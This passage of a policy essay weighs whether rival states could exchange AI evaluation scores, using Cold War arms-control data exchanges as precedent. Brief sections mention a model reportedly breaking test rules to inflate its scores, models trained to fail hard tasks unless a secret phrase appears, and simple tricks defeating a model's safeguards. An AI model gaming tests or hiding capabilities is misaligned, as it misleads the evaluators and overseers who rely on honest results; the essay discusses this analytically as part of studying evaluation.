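These figures all put the best Chinese models months behind, not years, but have little else in common. GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability, while Kimi K3 was closer in general ability. UK AISI's range comes from two kinds of task. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short exercises and almost seven on simulated networks, where a model has to plan a long attack. The institute warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its results. Outsiders have published much less on biology, the other main field of danger testing. The nonprofit SaferAI put GLM-5.2 "only a few months behind" leading American models on biology and hacking tasks, according to The Next Web's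 *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

The measured lag also depends on the date used. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored about the same as an Anthropic model that was 64 days old when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December Raschka put the lag at 93 days, although neither model had changed. Measured on 23 October, when Moonshot first let customers use Kimi, the lag was 52 days.

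A steady lag can also hide a growing difference in ability. At 58 points a month, a four-month lag makes the leader's odds of solving a task about 3.5 times the follower's. If the pace of progress doubles, the same lag makes them 12.5 times the follower's. UK AISI concluded in December that the gap had broadly held since July, but the models on both sides had become much more dangerous.

Trends in the lag are also hard to interpret. In *Prediction*, Dborin extrapolated the shrinking gap on a chart and forecast that an open-weight model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026, but Raschka found a lag of 93 days on that date. Whether a model has caught up also depends on the index. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on another Artificial Analysis index. It is less clear whether Kimi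 matched the best American models. GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index that week, but a newer Anthropic model was well ahead of Kimi on Raschka's measure in December.

Most of these figures also compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is only roughly a comparison of China with the United States. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier in Raschka's comparison. Anyone who judged the United States by its open-weight models would conclude that it trailed China by three months.

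### What testers miss

Outsiders can rarely test a model between its completion and its release, so evaluations can misstate the the gap between two states. Suppose American companies hold a new model back for five months and Chinese companies for two. If the released American models are three months ahead, the real gap is six months. These delays vary from model to model. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders of important software, and Z.ai put off publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 while it finished safety work. Exchanging results on unreleased models would remove this error, but only if each state submitted its best model.

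The effort testers put into a model can change its score by more than the gap they are trying to measure. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of work by the research group Lyptus, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex originally completed half of the hacking tasks that take a human expert 3.1 hours. When the testers reran the tasks it had failed and let it produce far more text while it worked, the figure rose to 10.5 hours. That figure had been doubling every 5.7 months among models released since 2024, so the increase was equivalent to about ten months of progress, more than any lag in the table. Some of the increase may have come from the second try rather than the larger text allowance.

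Smaller choices about how to run a test also affect the measured gap. CAISI ran its mathematics tests on GLM-5.2 with a prompt that Z.ai recommended, and without it the scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower. UK AISI acknowledged that it had probably underestimated open-weight models slightly because it did not tune its setup to them. The joint test of Kimi K3 used American models with some of their safeguards switched off to measure their full ability, which required the American companies' cooperation. If two states each tried harder to get the best performance from their own models than from the rival's, both would believe the gap was more favourable to them than it really was.

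Benchmarks can also be faulty. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI had looked at eight benchmarks by late October. It confirmed only one as sound, judged three flawed, and lacked enough information on the other four.

### The tester's stake

Every estimate in the table comes from testers in the United States or Britain. CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which also restricts chip exports to China. A Chinese official might suspect that CAISI reports a long lag to show that the restrictions work, and McGuire did cite a seven-month lead as evidence for them. CAISI committed to a fixed list of tests, which partly answers that suspicion, but it chose the tests itself.

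Competing companies have more obvious interests in the results. Abdullahi reported in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models* that Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a rival to the top American models in coding and cybersecurity, but in Barry's test it was six to seven months behind in hacking. Anthropic tested the same model, and Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) stressed both its strength and its danger in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*. Simple tricks got past its safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time but never worked against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic benefits if customers believe this, but it may still be true. CAISI had already rated GLM-5.3 the strongest open-weight model at hacking, so Anthropic had official support at least for its claim about the model's strength.

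If both governments agreed on the tasks, conditions and scoring of a shared evaluation before either saw a result, neither could easily dismiss the outcome as the other's propaganda. They would still have to keep the questions from their own developers.

### Hiding strength and faking it

A state that wants to look stronger than it is could cheat on the test. Its developers could train the model on leaked questions or, if the test ran on their own computers, have human experts secretly help the model. A trailing state might do this to bargain as an equal, and a leader might do it to persuade its rival that it could not catch up.

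A model can also inflate its own score without instruction from its developer. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security firm Irregular found GLM-5.3 had broken the rules of some tests. A grader that checks only the final answer would count an answer obtained this way as skill. Testers can catch this by reading the full record of the model's work, which a rival would also have to be willing to share.

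It is easier for a state to hide its capabilities than to exaggerate them. It can submit last year's model, or train its best one to fail hard tasks unless the prompt contains a secret phrase. It may do this to avoid new export controls, to keep its rival from speeding up, or, if it is ahead, to save its best capability for a crisis. Testers who have the model's weights can sometimes bring out a hidden skill by training the model a little further, but they can do far less without the weights.

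Some weakening is also innocent, though it may look much the same from outside. Moonshot said it had cut data about hacking from Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The model still matched Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, in UK AISI's simulated networks. We can't tell from UK AISI's score whether the cut had little effect or Moonshot could build a better hacking model than the one it released.

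A state cannot hide the strength of its models for long when its companies are racing to sell them. If it reports that its best model completes 35 of 100 tasks, and two months later one of its companies sells a model that completes 60, the rival will question the first figure. A government laboratory with no customers could hide a model's strength for much longer.

### Counting computing power instead

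Computing power may be a poor measure of a rival's AI capabilities, though governments might prefer it to evaluations because satellites can see data centres, whereas a state can make its models score badly on purpose. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better methods, not more computing, had accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and outsiders had typically guessed too high.

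Suppose state A's methods need only a third as much computing as state B's for the same result. If B trains a model with twice as much computing as A, a rival that counts chips will think B is ahead, even though A's model is better. Outsiders can't see the methods, and if they also overestimate the computing, they will misjudge both.

Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. It may be a better guide to how fast a state can improve than to what its models can do now. The speed of improvement is close to what Gerald Spicer wanted to know about German shipyards in 1909. A government that wanted to know both a rival's current capabilities and how fast it can improve would need test scores and a count of chips.

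### What a rival could believe

A high score on fresh questions, in a test that the rival's own experts watched, would be strong evidence that a model had at least that much ability. A low score would prove little, because the testers might not have tried hard enough, the developer might have hidden something, or a better model might exist elsewhere.

Each score is therefore a minimum, and the difference between two minimums can overstate or understate the true gap. Suppose A scores 60 out of 100 and B scores 35, but A's true ability is anywhere from 60 to 75 and B's from 35 to 55. The measured gap is 25 points, but the true gap could be anywhere from 5 to 40. Both governments could reasonably conclude that they were months rather than years apart, and judge which was stronger in a particular field, but it would be unreasonable to plan around an exact figure such as eight months.

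Evaluations can prove that a state has a capability but not that it lacks one, and this weakens the case for reassurance more than the case that disclosure speeds up a race. A state that fears a hidden breakthrough cannot rule one out from its rival's test results, while a state deciding whether to start a crash programme needs only one good result to know that its rival has succeeded. The weaker side also keeps some of the protection of secrecy, since its rival can never be sure that a low score came from the weaker side's best model.

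## Data exchanges and notifications in arms agreements, and what they achieved

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could each observe part of the other's military strength and had to guess at the rest. In the 1970s they began to share some of the missing information under treaties that relied on data exchanges and notifications. In a data exchange, a state provides figures on its own weapons at set times. A notification is a message a state must send when a listed event occurs, such as a missile launch or the movement of a weapon. The practice lasted until 2023, long enough to show how rivals use accurate information about each other's forces.

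### The first agreed figures

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to their first limits on long-range missiles without the Soviet Union providing a list of its forces. In May 1972, at the end of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed an interim agreement that barred both countries from starting new fixed launchers for long-range land-based missiles but gave no totals for them. The agreement limited submarine missile launchers to the numbers "operational and under construction" on the day of signing, according to the text reprinted by the National Academies. A protocol, reproduced by Aerospace Corporation (2021), set starting levels of 656 submarine launchers for the United States and 740 for the Soviet Union, and let the two countries reach 710 and 950 by scrapping older launchers. American officials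 counted Soviet missiles from satellite photographs, and Soviet negotiators mostly used American figures when discussing their own forces.

Many Soviet negotiators knew their own country's weapons only by their Western names. "We did not even know the names of our own weapons," Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, said at a later conference whose transcript is in the National Security Archive. Moscow sometimes asked him to get information from the Americans, and he came to suspect that they knew more about Soviet forces than he did. During SALT I, a Soviet general reportedly asked an American delegate not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of the Soviet civilians.

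The Soviet Union first supplied figures of its own for the next treaty, SALT II. Vladimir Semenov, its chief negotiator, reportedly remarked that doing so repealed 400 years of Russian history. Brezhnev and President Jimmy Carter signed the treaty in Vienna on 18 June 1979, and each side declared what it had on that day. The Federation of American Scientists (1979) keeps the text. The main figures were:

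| Launchers and bombers, June 1979 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based long-range missiles | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| Of these, with several warheads each | 550 | 608 |
| Submarine missiles | 656 | 950 |
| Of these, with several warheads each | 496 | 144 |
| Heavy bombers | 573 | 156 |
| Total | 2,283 | 2,504 |

The treaty allowed each side 2,400 strategic launchers and bombers, falling to 2,250 at the end of 1981. To reach 2,250, the Soviet Union would have had to remove 254 and the United States 33. Comparison with an earlier set of figures also showed how fast the Soviet Union was adding launchers for missiles with several warheads. The number rose from 704 on 1 November 1978 to 752 seven and a half months later.

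The figures exchanged under SALT II gave Washington little new information. According to an official history, also kept by the Federation of American Scientists, the United States "did not require (and did not rely upon)" them to check compliance. Their purpose was to make both sides apply the treaty in the same way, which required agreeing on what to count, often a harder task than the counting itself. American officials suspected that a Soviet bomber they called Backfire could reach the United States, Soviet officials denied that it was a heavy bomber, and counting Backfires could not settle the dispute. The treaty left the Backfire out, and Brezhnev gave Carter a written assurance that the Soviet Union would build no more than 30 a year. Vigil, in *The Nuclear Arms Race in Europe*, argues that conflicting definitions of equality likewise prolonged the race in missiles based in Europe.

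### Adding places and movements

SALT II never entered into force, because Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The next treaty, the 1987 Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF), went much further. President Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. A memorandum listed the missiles and launchers at each base, with map coordinates, site diagrams, and the dimensions inspectors would need to recognise each missile. By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

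In May 1988 the two governments also agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice before launching any long-range missile from land or a submarine. Each notice includes the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads will come down. It is meant to keep the rival's radar crews from mistaking a test for an attack, and it does not reveal how well the missile works.

START I, which President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed in 1991, combined these measures. The Luxembourg Forum's *Salutary Effect of Openness*, apparently the recollections of a participant on the Soviet side, reports about a hundred kinds of notification and dozens of types of inspection. The treaty text posted by Equipo Nizkor shows that every missile of a given type counted as the same number of warheads, set in advance in a memorandum. A missile of a type listed at ten warheads counted as ten even if it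 carried six. This rule spared inspectors much of the work of looking inside missiles, but both governments knew that the resulting total was artificial.

NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact also agreed to exchange data on conventional weapons. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe allowed each alliance 20,000 tanks between the Atlantic and the Urals, and set ceilings for other armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. Every year each state reported how many of each type it held, in which units and at which sites.

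The rivals told each other how many weapons of each type they had, where they kept them and when they moved them. They very rarely disclosed how good the weapons were, and they kept accuracy, reliability and warhead design secret.

### One missile under New START

New START, the last of these treaties, took effect on 5 February 2011. It limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The two sides had to exchange a first full set of figures by 22 March. After that, each had to send the other an update within 30 days of the end of every six-month period, giving its figures as of 1 March or 1 September.

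The notifications kept the lists current between updates. *New START Treaty Implementation Update*, a 2012 American progress report, reported over 2,300 notifications. By early 2023 the total had passed 25,000, an average of nearly six a day over twelve years.

The history of a single Yars, a Russian long-range missile carried on a heavy truck, shows how the system worked. The missile had a permanent identifying number. Russia had to notify the United States 48 hours before it left the factory at Votkinsk. When a crew loaded it onto a launcher at a base, its status changed from non-deployed to deployed, and Russia had five days to report the change. The next update included the missile and its warheads in the totals for that base.

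An American team could then fly to Russia at short notice and choose this base for a Type One inspection. Russian officers had to state how many warheads each deployed missile there carried. The inspectors picked one missile, and the Russians opened its nose. The Russians could drape covers over the warheads to hide their shape, but the inspectors still had to be able to count them, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. If the Russians had listed four warheads and the inspectors counted four, the inspection confirmed one entry. The treaty permitted ten inspections of this kind a year, and eight of another kind that mainly covered weapons that were not deployed.

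Ten missiles is a small sample, but a state that cheated could not know which ones the inspectors would pick. If one missile in ten carried an undeclared warhead, ten random picks would all miss with a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, so the inspectors would have a 65 per cent chance of catching at least one in a single year.

If Russia later fired the Yars in a test, it would send a launch notice. If it scrapped the missile instead, it would report that too, and the missile would come off the lists.

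### Telemetry

Telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios to the ground during a test flight, was the one important exception to the lack of information about weapons' quality. Engineers need these measurements because the missile usually ends up in pieces or at the bottom of the sea. A rival who picks up the signal gets the same data. *SALT II* (1979), a paper from Ohio State University's Mershon Center, explains that data on fuel flow were one way to calculate a missile's range, launch weight and throw-weight, the load it can send towards a target. Throw-weight limits the number and size of the warheads a missile can carry.

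The calculation needs little more than school physics. Suppose the last stage of a missile burns 100 kilograms of fuel a second, and the exhaust leaves at 3,000 metres a second. The thrust is the product of the two, or 300,000 newtons. If the missile's instruments record the engine accelerating it at 60 metres per second squared just before the fuel runs out, its mass at that moment is 300,000 / 60, or 5,000 kilograms. If the empty stage accounts for 2,000 kilograms of that, the load is the remaining 3,000 kilograms.

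Data from missile flight tests is the closest thing to an AI evaluation result that rivals have exchanged. It measures what a missile did in a test without showing how to build one. It also gives only a minimum, because engineers can test a missile with a lighter payload than it could carry. START I addressed this by crediting each type of missile with the greatest throw-weight demonstrated in any of its flight tests.

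Telemetry was also the hardest subject for the two sides to agree on. SALT II let them encrypt it unless encryption impeded verification of the treaty, which left each side to judge what the other needed to know. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, the American negotiator Edward Rowny called the rule a "Catch 22". He said the Soviet side promised not to encrypt any data that the treaty covered, then kept the treaty from covering the data Americans wanted. The dispute lasted for years. When the Soviet Union deployed a missile that Americans called the SS-25, Washington said it was a forbidden new type, and Moscow said it was a permitted update of an old one. The answer depended partly on the missile's throw-weight, which was harder for Americans to determine because Soviet engineers were encrypting the telemetry. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation,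 Reagan cited both the missile and the encryption when he abandoned the SALT II limits in 1986.

START I, by contrast, required each side, with narrow exceptions, to broadcast its telemetry without encryption and, after every test launch of a long-range missile, to hand over recordings with the data needed to interpret them. It did so because it capped the combined throw-weight of each side's missiles, and nobody could check that cap by counting missiles.

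New START had no such cap, and its telemetry rule was much weaker. The two sides exchanged data on an equal number of launches, set by mutual agreement at no more than five a year, and each chose which of its own flights to share. Russia had resisted sharing more because it was testing new missiles and the United States was not, so a full exchange would have shown the Americans new technology and the Russians little that was new. If Russia flew ten tests in a year and the United States flew four, START I would have required data on all 14, while New START could require data on no more than four from each. Both countries thus disclosed less about the quality of their weapons once no limit depended on it.

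### What the exchanges settled

Officials who used the figures valued them. According to the 2012 progress report, they gave "a very detailed picture" of both forces, which inspections could then confirm. Their value is harder to establish. When the US Senate approved START I, it asked for an assessment of the country's military gains and losses from arms treaties. Hafemeister, in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, complains that the government's reply dwelt on smaller issues and never made the assessment. Without it, the evidence consists of individual cases.

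Some figures exposed discrepancies that the two sides then resolved. In November 1990 the Soviet Union declared far fewer weapons under the conventional forces treaty than Western governments had estimated, partly because it had moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, outside the treaty's area, and had reassigned some army units to the navy and claimed that their tanks no longer counted. Western governments held up ratification. In June 1991 the Soviet government agreed to count the disputed units and promised to destroy or convert about 14,500 of the weapons beyond the Urals. By 1995 treaty members had got rid of more than 50,000 pieces of equipment. Without a Soviet declaration to compare with their own estimates, Western officials would have had a much weaker basis for objecting.

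Disputes over figures could also stall talks. In an earlier negotiation on troops in central Europe, the Warsaw Pact declared its troop numbers in 1976, and NATO believed the true figure was about 150,000 higher. They argued over the difference for most of the next decade and never reached an agreement. A declaration that the other side does not believe may be worse than none, because the state that made it cannot easily take it back.

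Undeclared weapons did lasting damage to trust when they were revealed. In 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had missiles of a type the INF Treaty banned. The Soviet Union had supplied them before signing the treaty but had not mentioned them in the memorandum, so American officials accused it of bad faith. A more serious dispute began after 2013, when the United States concluded that a new Russian cruise missile could fly further than the treaty's limit of 500 kilometres. In January 2019 Russia showed foreign officers the missile's launch container and said the missile's range was 480 kilometres. The display could not prove this, so it convinced few Western governments, and the United States left the treaty that August. Performance data might have helped, but the treaty did not provide for exchanging any.

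To meet New START's limits, the United States converted some bombers to non-nuclear use and disabled four missile tubes on each of its submarines. From 2018 Russia complained that it could not confirm these changes were permanent. American officials rejected the complaint, but the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that a US law of July 2025 provided $62 million for work that would allow the tubes to be reopened, starting after the treaty ended. Russia had received accurate figures but reasonably suspected that the reductions could be reversed.

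The figures also did not show how fast a rival could build up, which was Gerald Spicer's worry in 1909. New START counted a bomber as one warhead although it could carry many. Each of the 400 deployed American land-based missiles carries one warhead, but about half could carry three. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that if both countries loaded as many warheads as they could, their deployed arsenals would nearly double.

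The figures could also mislead the public, because the warhead count could change without anyone building a weapon. A submarine's missiles dropped out of the count when it went in for long maintenance and came back when the submarine returned. An American submarine with 20 missiles and four or five warheads on each would shift the total by 80 to 100. A 2021 Defense Daily headline, *Russia Added 100-Plus Warheads Under New START in Last Year*, could therefore suggest a buildup even if Russia had built no new warheads.

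### How Russia reacted to a visible gap

The treaties' best evidence about a state that knows it is behind comes from launcher counts. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *START Counting* gives the first New START figures, from February 2011. The United States had 1,800 warheads on 882 deployed missiles and bombers, and Russia had 1,537 on 521. Russia was already under both limits on deployed weapons and could have deployed 179 more missiles or bombers without breaking the treaty, though it still had to cut its total of deployed and non-deployed launchers from 865 to 800.

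Russia hardly used this room to build up. In September 2022 it declared 540 deployed missiles and bombers and the United States declared 659, so the gap had shrunk from 361 to 119, mainly through American cuts. Russia's military did look for another way to compensate. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*, it built newer missiles that could carry more warheads and kept most of the extra warheads in storage. So the trailing state did not race to close a confirmed gap, but it was not content with the gap either. The limits explain much of this restraint, since Russia knew that the United States had to reduce its forces and could not build them back up. Russia's budget probably explains some of the rest.

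### The end of New START

The exchange was fairly resilient at first. Inspections stopped by agreement in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, but the exchange of figures continued. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* records that both governments published new figures on 1 March 2022, a week after Russia invaded Ukraine.

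The data exchanges and notifications stopped a year later. On 28 February 2023 Russia notified the United States that it was suspending the treaty, and it sent no further data or notifications. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* lists President Vladimir Putin's conditions for resuming: the United States had to end its support for Ukraine, and Britain and France had to join the talks. Neither condition concerned the accuracy of the data. The United States withheld its own update in response, but published its overall totals in May. Russia did not publish its own, and on 1 June the United States stopped sending notifications too, as described in the U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023).

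Russia still promised to stay within the limits, so for three years the limits remained without data exchanges. In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the U.S. State Department expressed high confidence that Russia had done nothing on a large scale above the limits in 2024. It thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year, but it could not tell. Russia's last declaration, in September 2022, had been 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. American satellites and other sensors could still rule out a major build-up. The data exchange had made U.S. estimates more precise, though the department conceded that even a full exchange would have left some uncertainty about the exact number.

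The department called the matter "a serious compliance concern", although a handful of warheads among 1,550 makes no military difference. Members of Congress used Russia's conduct to argue that such agreements were worthless, and in late 2023 a bipartisan commission recommended a range of options for expanding the American arsenal. The Biden administration's 2024 nuclear strategy did not order an increase. Losing the data therefore gave advocates of a build-up another argument, but it did not lead to a build-up within at least two years. The effect is hard to isolate because the same people were also reacting to China. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The End of New START* cites a Pentagon estimate that China's stockpile had nearly tripled since 2020.

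New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025 Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year, without verification. President Donald Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the United States never formally accepted. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Later in February, a State Department official said he knew of no informal understanding to keep the limits. In September the Kremlin said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

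Nothing has replaced New START. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Trump wants a new treaty that includes China, but China has little reason to accept limits because it has just over 600 warheads while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000, according to Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

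The 1988 agreement on notices of missile launches did not expire with New START, and Russia said in 2023 that it would keep sending them. These notices reveal almost nothing about either side's strength, and both sides benefit equally if nobody mistakes a test for an attack. That may be why they outlasted the other exchanges. The channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing are discussing would be more like these notices than like an exchange of evaluation scores.

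### Which came first, restraint or transparency

With nuclear weapons, disclosure mostly came after restraint, contrary to what we would expect if openness calmed a race by itself. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted limits in 1972 without a Soviet list of weapons. They agreed on the SALT II ceiling of 2,400 in Vladivostok in November 1974, more than four years before they signed the data on their forces. In the autumn of 1991, Bush and Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, without a treaty, a data exchange or inspectors.

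American satellites, however, had made the early limits possible by letting Washington count Soviet launchers without Moscow's permission. A government would find restraint much harder to justify if it could see nothing of its rival's forces. So states had some knowledge of their rivals' forces before they agreed to limits, but they had gathered it themselves.

Gorbachev's reforms are the best evidence for the opposite order, in which political change leads to disclosure. Von Hippel and Kurokawa (2021), in *Citizen Scientist*, describe openness as one of the strategies that the physicist Frank von Hippel and Gorbachev's advisers devised to end the arms race. Openness was part of a larger effort to reform the Soviet Union and bring it into the world economy. Disclosure and disarmament then advanced together, and both followed from the Soviet leadership's decision to change relations with the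 West. A treaty clause on data exchange could not have produced that decision.

### Exchange without limits

An exchange of AI scores would not be tied to any limits on AI. The nearest precedent is the Vienna Document, a set of political commitments that European and North American states, including Russia and the United States, adopted in 1990 and last revised in 2011. It does not limit any state's forces. Each state reports its units, troop numbers, major weapons and defence budget every year, gives at least 42 days' notice of exercises with 9,000 troops or more, and accepts a few inspections.

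The Vienna Document worked for routine exchanges but failed as a safeguard. States need not announce an exercise in advance if the troops themselves get no warning, and Russia made heavy use of this exception for large snap exercises. In February 2022, with Russian forces massed on its border, Ukraine invoked a clause that obliges a state to explain unusual military activity within 48 hours. Russia did not answer, and it invaded two weeks later. It later stopped taking part in the annual data exchange. Russia gave up little by doing so, because the document did not limit other states' forces.

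The nuclear data exchanges were also sustained by limits on both countries' arsenals. When Russia reported 1,549 warheads, it learned in return that the United States was also staying below 1,550, and it could plan on that. The Federation of American Scientists notes that both countries designed their modernisation programmes on the assumption that neither would exceed the treaty's levels. If China exchanged AI test scores with the United States, it would learn how far ahead the American models were, but the exchange would not stop the United States from extending its lead.

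Each of the two nuclear powers could also destroy the other whatever the exact launcher count, so the side with 361 fewer launchers could tolerate the difference. Nobody knows whether an AI lead of several months is equally harmless.

AI figures would also go out of date much faster. Most missiles serve for decades, so a missile that Russia declared in March was still the same in September. At the pace CAISI measured before May 2026, six months of progress would multiply the best American models' odds of solving a given task by nearly seven. If two governments exchanged figures every six months, as under New START, then for much of each period the figures would describe models that their companies had already replaced.

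## How states and competitors have reacted to proof that they were behind

When the New START figures confirmed that Russia had fewer launchers than the United States, Russia knew that the treaty would stop the United States from widening the gap. Some other states had no such protection when they learned that they were behind.

Suppose a shared test shows state B that its best models are eight months behind state A's. B can give up the race, or try to catch up by spending more and cutting its safety testing. It can look for a cheaper way to reduce A's advantage, such as stronger defences against cyberattacks. Its leaders can dispute the result, hide it from their own public, or offer A a deal while they still have something to bargain with. The Soviet Union did all of these at various times, and because some of its archives have since opened, historians can check what its leaders knew when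 they made these choices.

### The Soviet bomb after Hiroshima

Stalin knew about the American atomic bomb project long before August 1945. In April 1942 the physicist Georgy Flerov wrote to him that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, which Flerov took as a sign of secret military work. Igor Kurchatov took charge of a small Soviet project early the next year and read what Soviet spies were sending home. By June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American bomb laboratory in Los Alamos, had given the Soviets a description of the plutonium bomb and told them a test was coming.

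On 20 August 1945 Stalin put the Soviet atomic bomb project under a special committee led by Lavrenty Beria, who had run the secret police. In January 1946 he told Kurchatov to stop working on a small scale and not to look for the cheapest methods. By 1950 the CIA thought between 330,000 and 460,000 people were working on it, most of them in uranium mining.

The historian David Holloway argues that Soviet leaders had not grasped the atomic bomb's importance until the United States used it. Beria had suspected that some spy reports were a trick to make the Soviet Union waste money, but the bomb's use removed that doubt.

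The proof also changed how Soviet scientists worked. They had ideas for a better bomb, but their leaders chose to copy the American one because they knew it worked. The copy exploded on 29 August 1949. The first Soviet-designed bomb, tested in 1951, was lighter and nearly twice as powerful.

The Soviet rush to build an atomic bomb harmed workers and villagers. The first plutonium reactor, in the southern Urals, started up in June 1948, and corrosion soon damaged the tubes that held its fuel. To repair it, workers had to unload the fuel in early 1949. The managers had no spare uranium, so they had workers sort through the radioactive pieces for reuse, and Kurchatov joined in. That year the average reactor worker received a radiation dose nearly 50 times today's usual annual limit. Between 1949 and 1956 the plant also poured liquid waste into the Techa River, exposing about 124,000 people downstream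 to radiation. The race explains only part of this harm, because Stalin's industries were careless with lives even when no rival was ahead.

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev used the prestige of Sputnik to claim a lead in missiles that he did not have. In January 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had begun mass production of intercontinental missiles. That November he told journalists that a single factory had turned out 250 missiles with hydrogen warheads in a year. His son Sergei, a rocket engineer, later recalled that when he asked how his father could say such things, Khrushchev replied that what mattered was for the Americans to believe it. The Soviet Union deployed only a handful of its first long-range missile, the R-7, which took many hours to prepare for launch.

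Many Americans believed that their country had fallen behind the Soviet Union. In December 1957 the Washington Post covered the Gaither Report, a secret study for President Eisenhower, under a headline describing the country as in "grave peril". *Soviet Progress vs. American Enterprise* connects the leak to the Democrats' claims of a "missile gap" in the 1960 election, which John F. Kennedy won, and to the military programmes that followed.

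American estimates of the Soviet missile force fell as better evidence came in. In February 1960, intelligence analysts expected the Soviet Union to have 140 to 200 long-range missiles on launchers by mid-1961. In June 1961, they estimated that it had 50 to 100 launchers. By September, after the new Corona satellite had photographed most of the likely sites, they had cut the estimate to 10 to 25, which was still too high.

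Roswell Gilpatric, Kennedy's deputy secretary of defence, told the broadcaster WGBH that he and Defence Secretary Robert McNamara had concluded by February or March 1961 that the missile gap was in America's favour. McNamara said so to reporters, which embarrassed the White House. Both men could have been right before the intelligence estimates changed, because the United States also had hundreds of bombers that could reach the Soviet Union.

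Kennedy had meanwhile begun to act on the missile gap he had campaigned on. In March 1961 he raised the planned number of Polaris missile submarines from 19 to 29 and doubled the factory capacity for Minuteman, a new land-based missile. The build-up continued after the gap had vanished, and by 1967 the United States had 41 of the submarines and 1,000 Minutemen. Khrushchev's boasts therefore hurt the Soviet Union, since they helped persuade the United States that it was behind and led it to extend the lead it already had.

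### Telling Moscow that Washington knew

On 21 October 1961 Gilpatric told business leaders in Hot Springs, Virginia, how many bombers, submarines and missiles the United States had. He said that even after a surprise attack, it could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could use in a first strike. Time's *Our Real Strength* reported that Kennedy and the State Department had approved the speech, and called it the administration's "sternest warning yet" to Russia about starting a war.

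Roswell Gilpatric said in his speech that the Iron Curtain was not so impenetrable that Americans had to accept "the Kremlin boasts" at face value, but he did not publish a count of Soviet missiles. Realtime1960s' *Kennedy spokesman anyone who attacks U.S. will be destroyed* reprints the line. In American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986*, he explained that the speech was meant for both Moscow, which was threatening Western access to Berlin, and America's allies in NATO.

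Khrushchev had always known that he was behind. The speech told him that the Americans knew it too, and it told everyone else.

Gilpatric's speech had few clear effects in the short run. The Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, answered two days later that his country would not be frightened. On 30 October the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb in history, at about 50 megatons, but Khrushchev had announced that test before the speech. He had also dropped his latest deadline for a settlement over Berlin four days before the speech, so the speech cannot have caused that decision. Washington still felt a need to reassure its own side. Smith circulated a draft presidential statement on the Soviet tests for a meeting on 2 November, in which the president would tell Americans that "we have not lost our lead" (Smith, 1961, *Memorandum from Smith to National Security Council*).

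### Did the speech help cause the Cuban missile crisis?

In May 1962 Khrushchev decided to secretly send nuclear missiles to Cuba, 36 of medium range and 24 of longer range. They would have roughly doubled the number of Soviet land-based missiles able to hit the United States, using weapons the Soviet Union already had in quantity.

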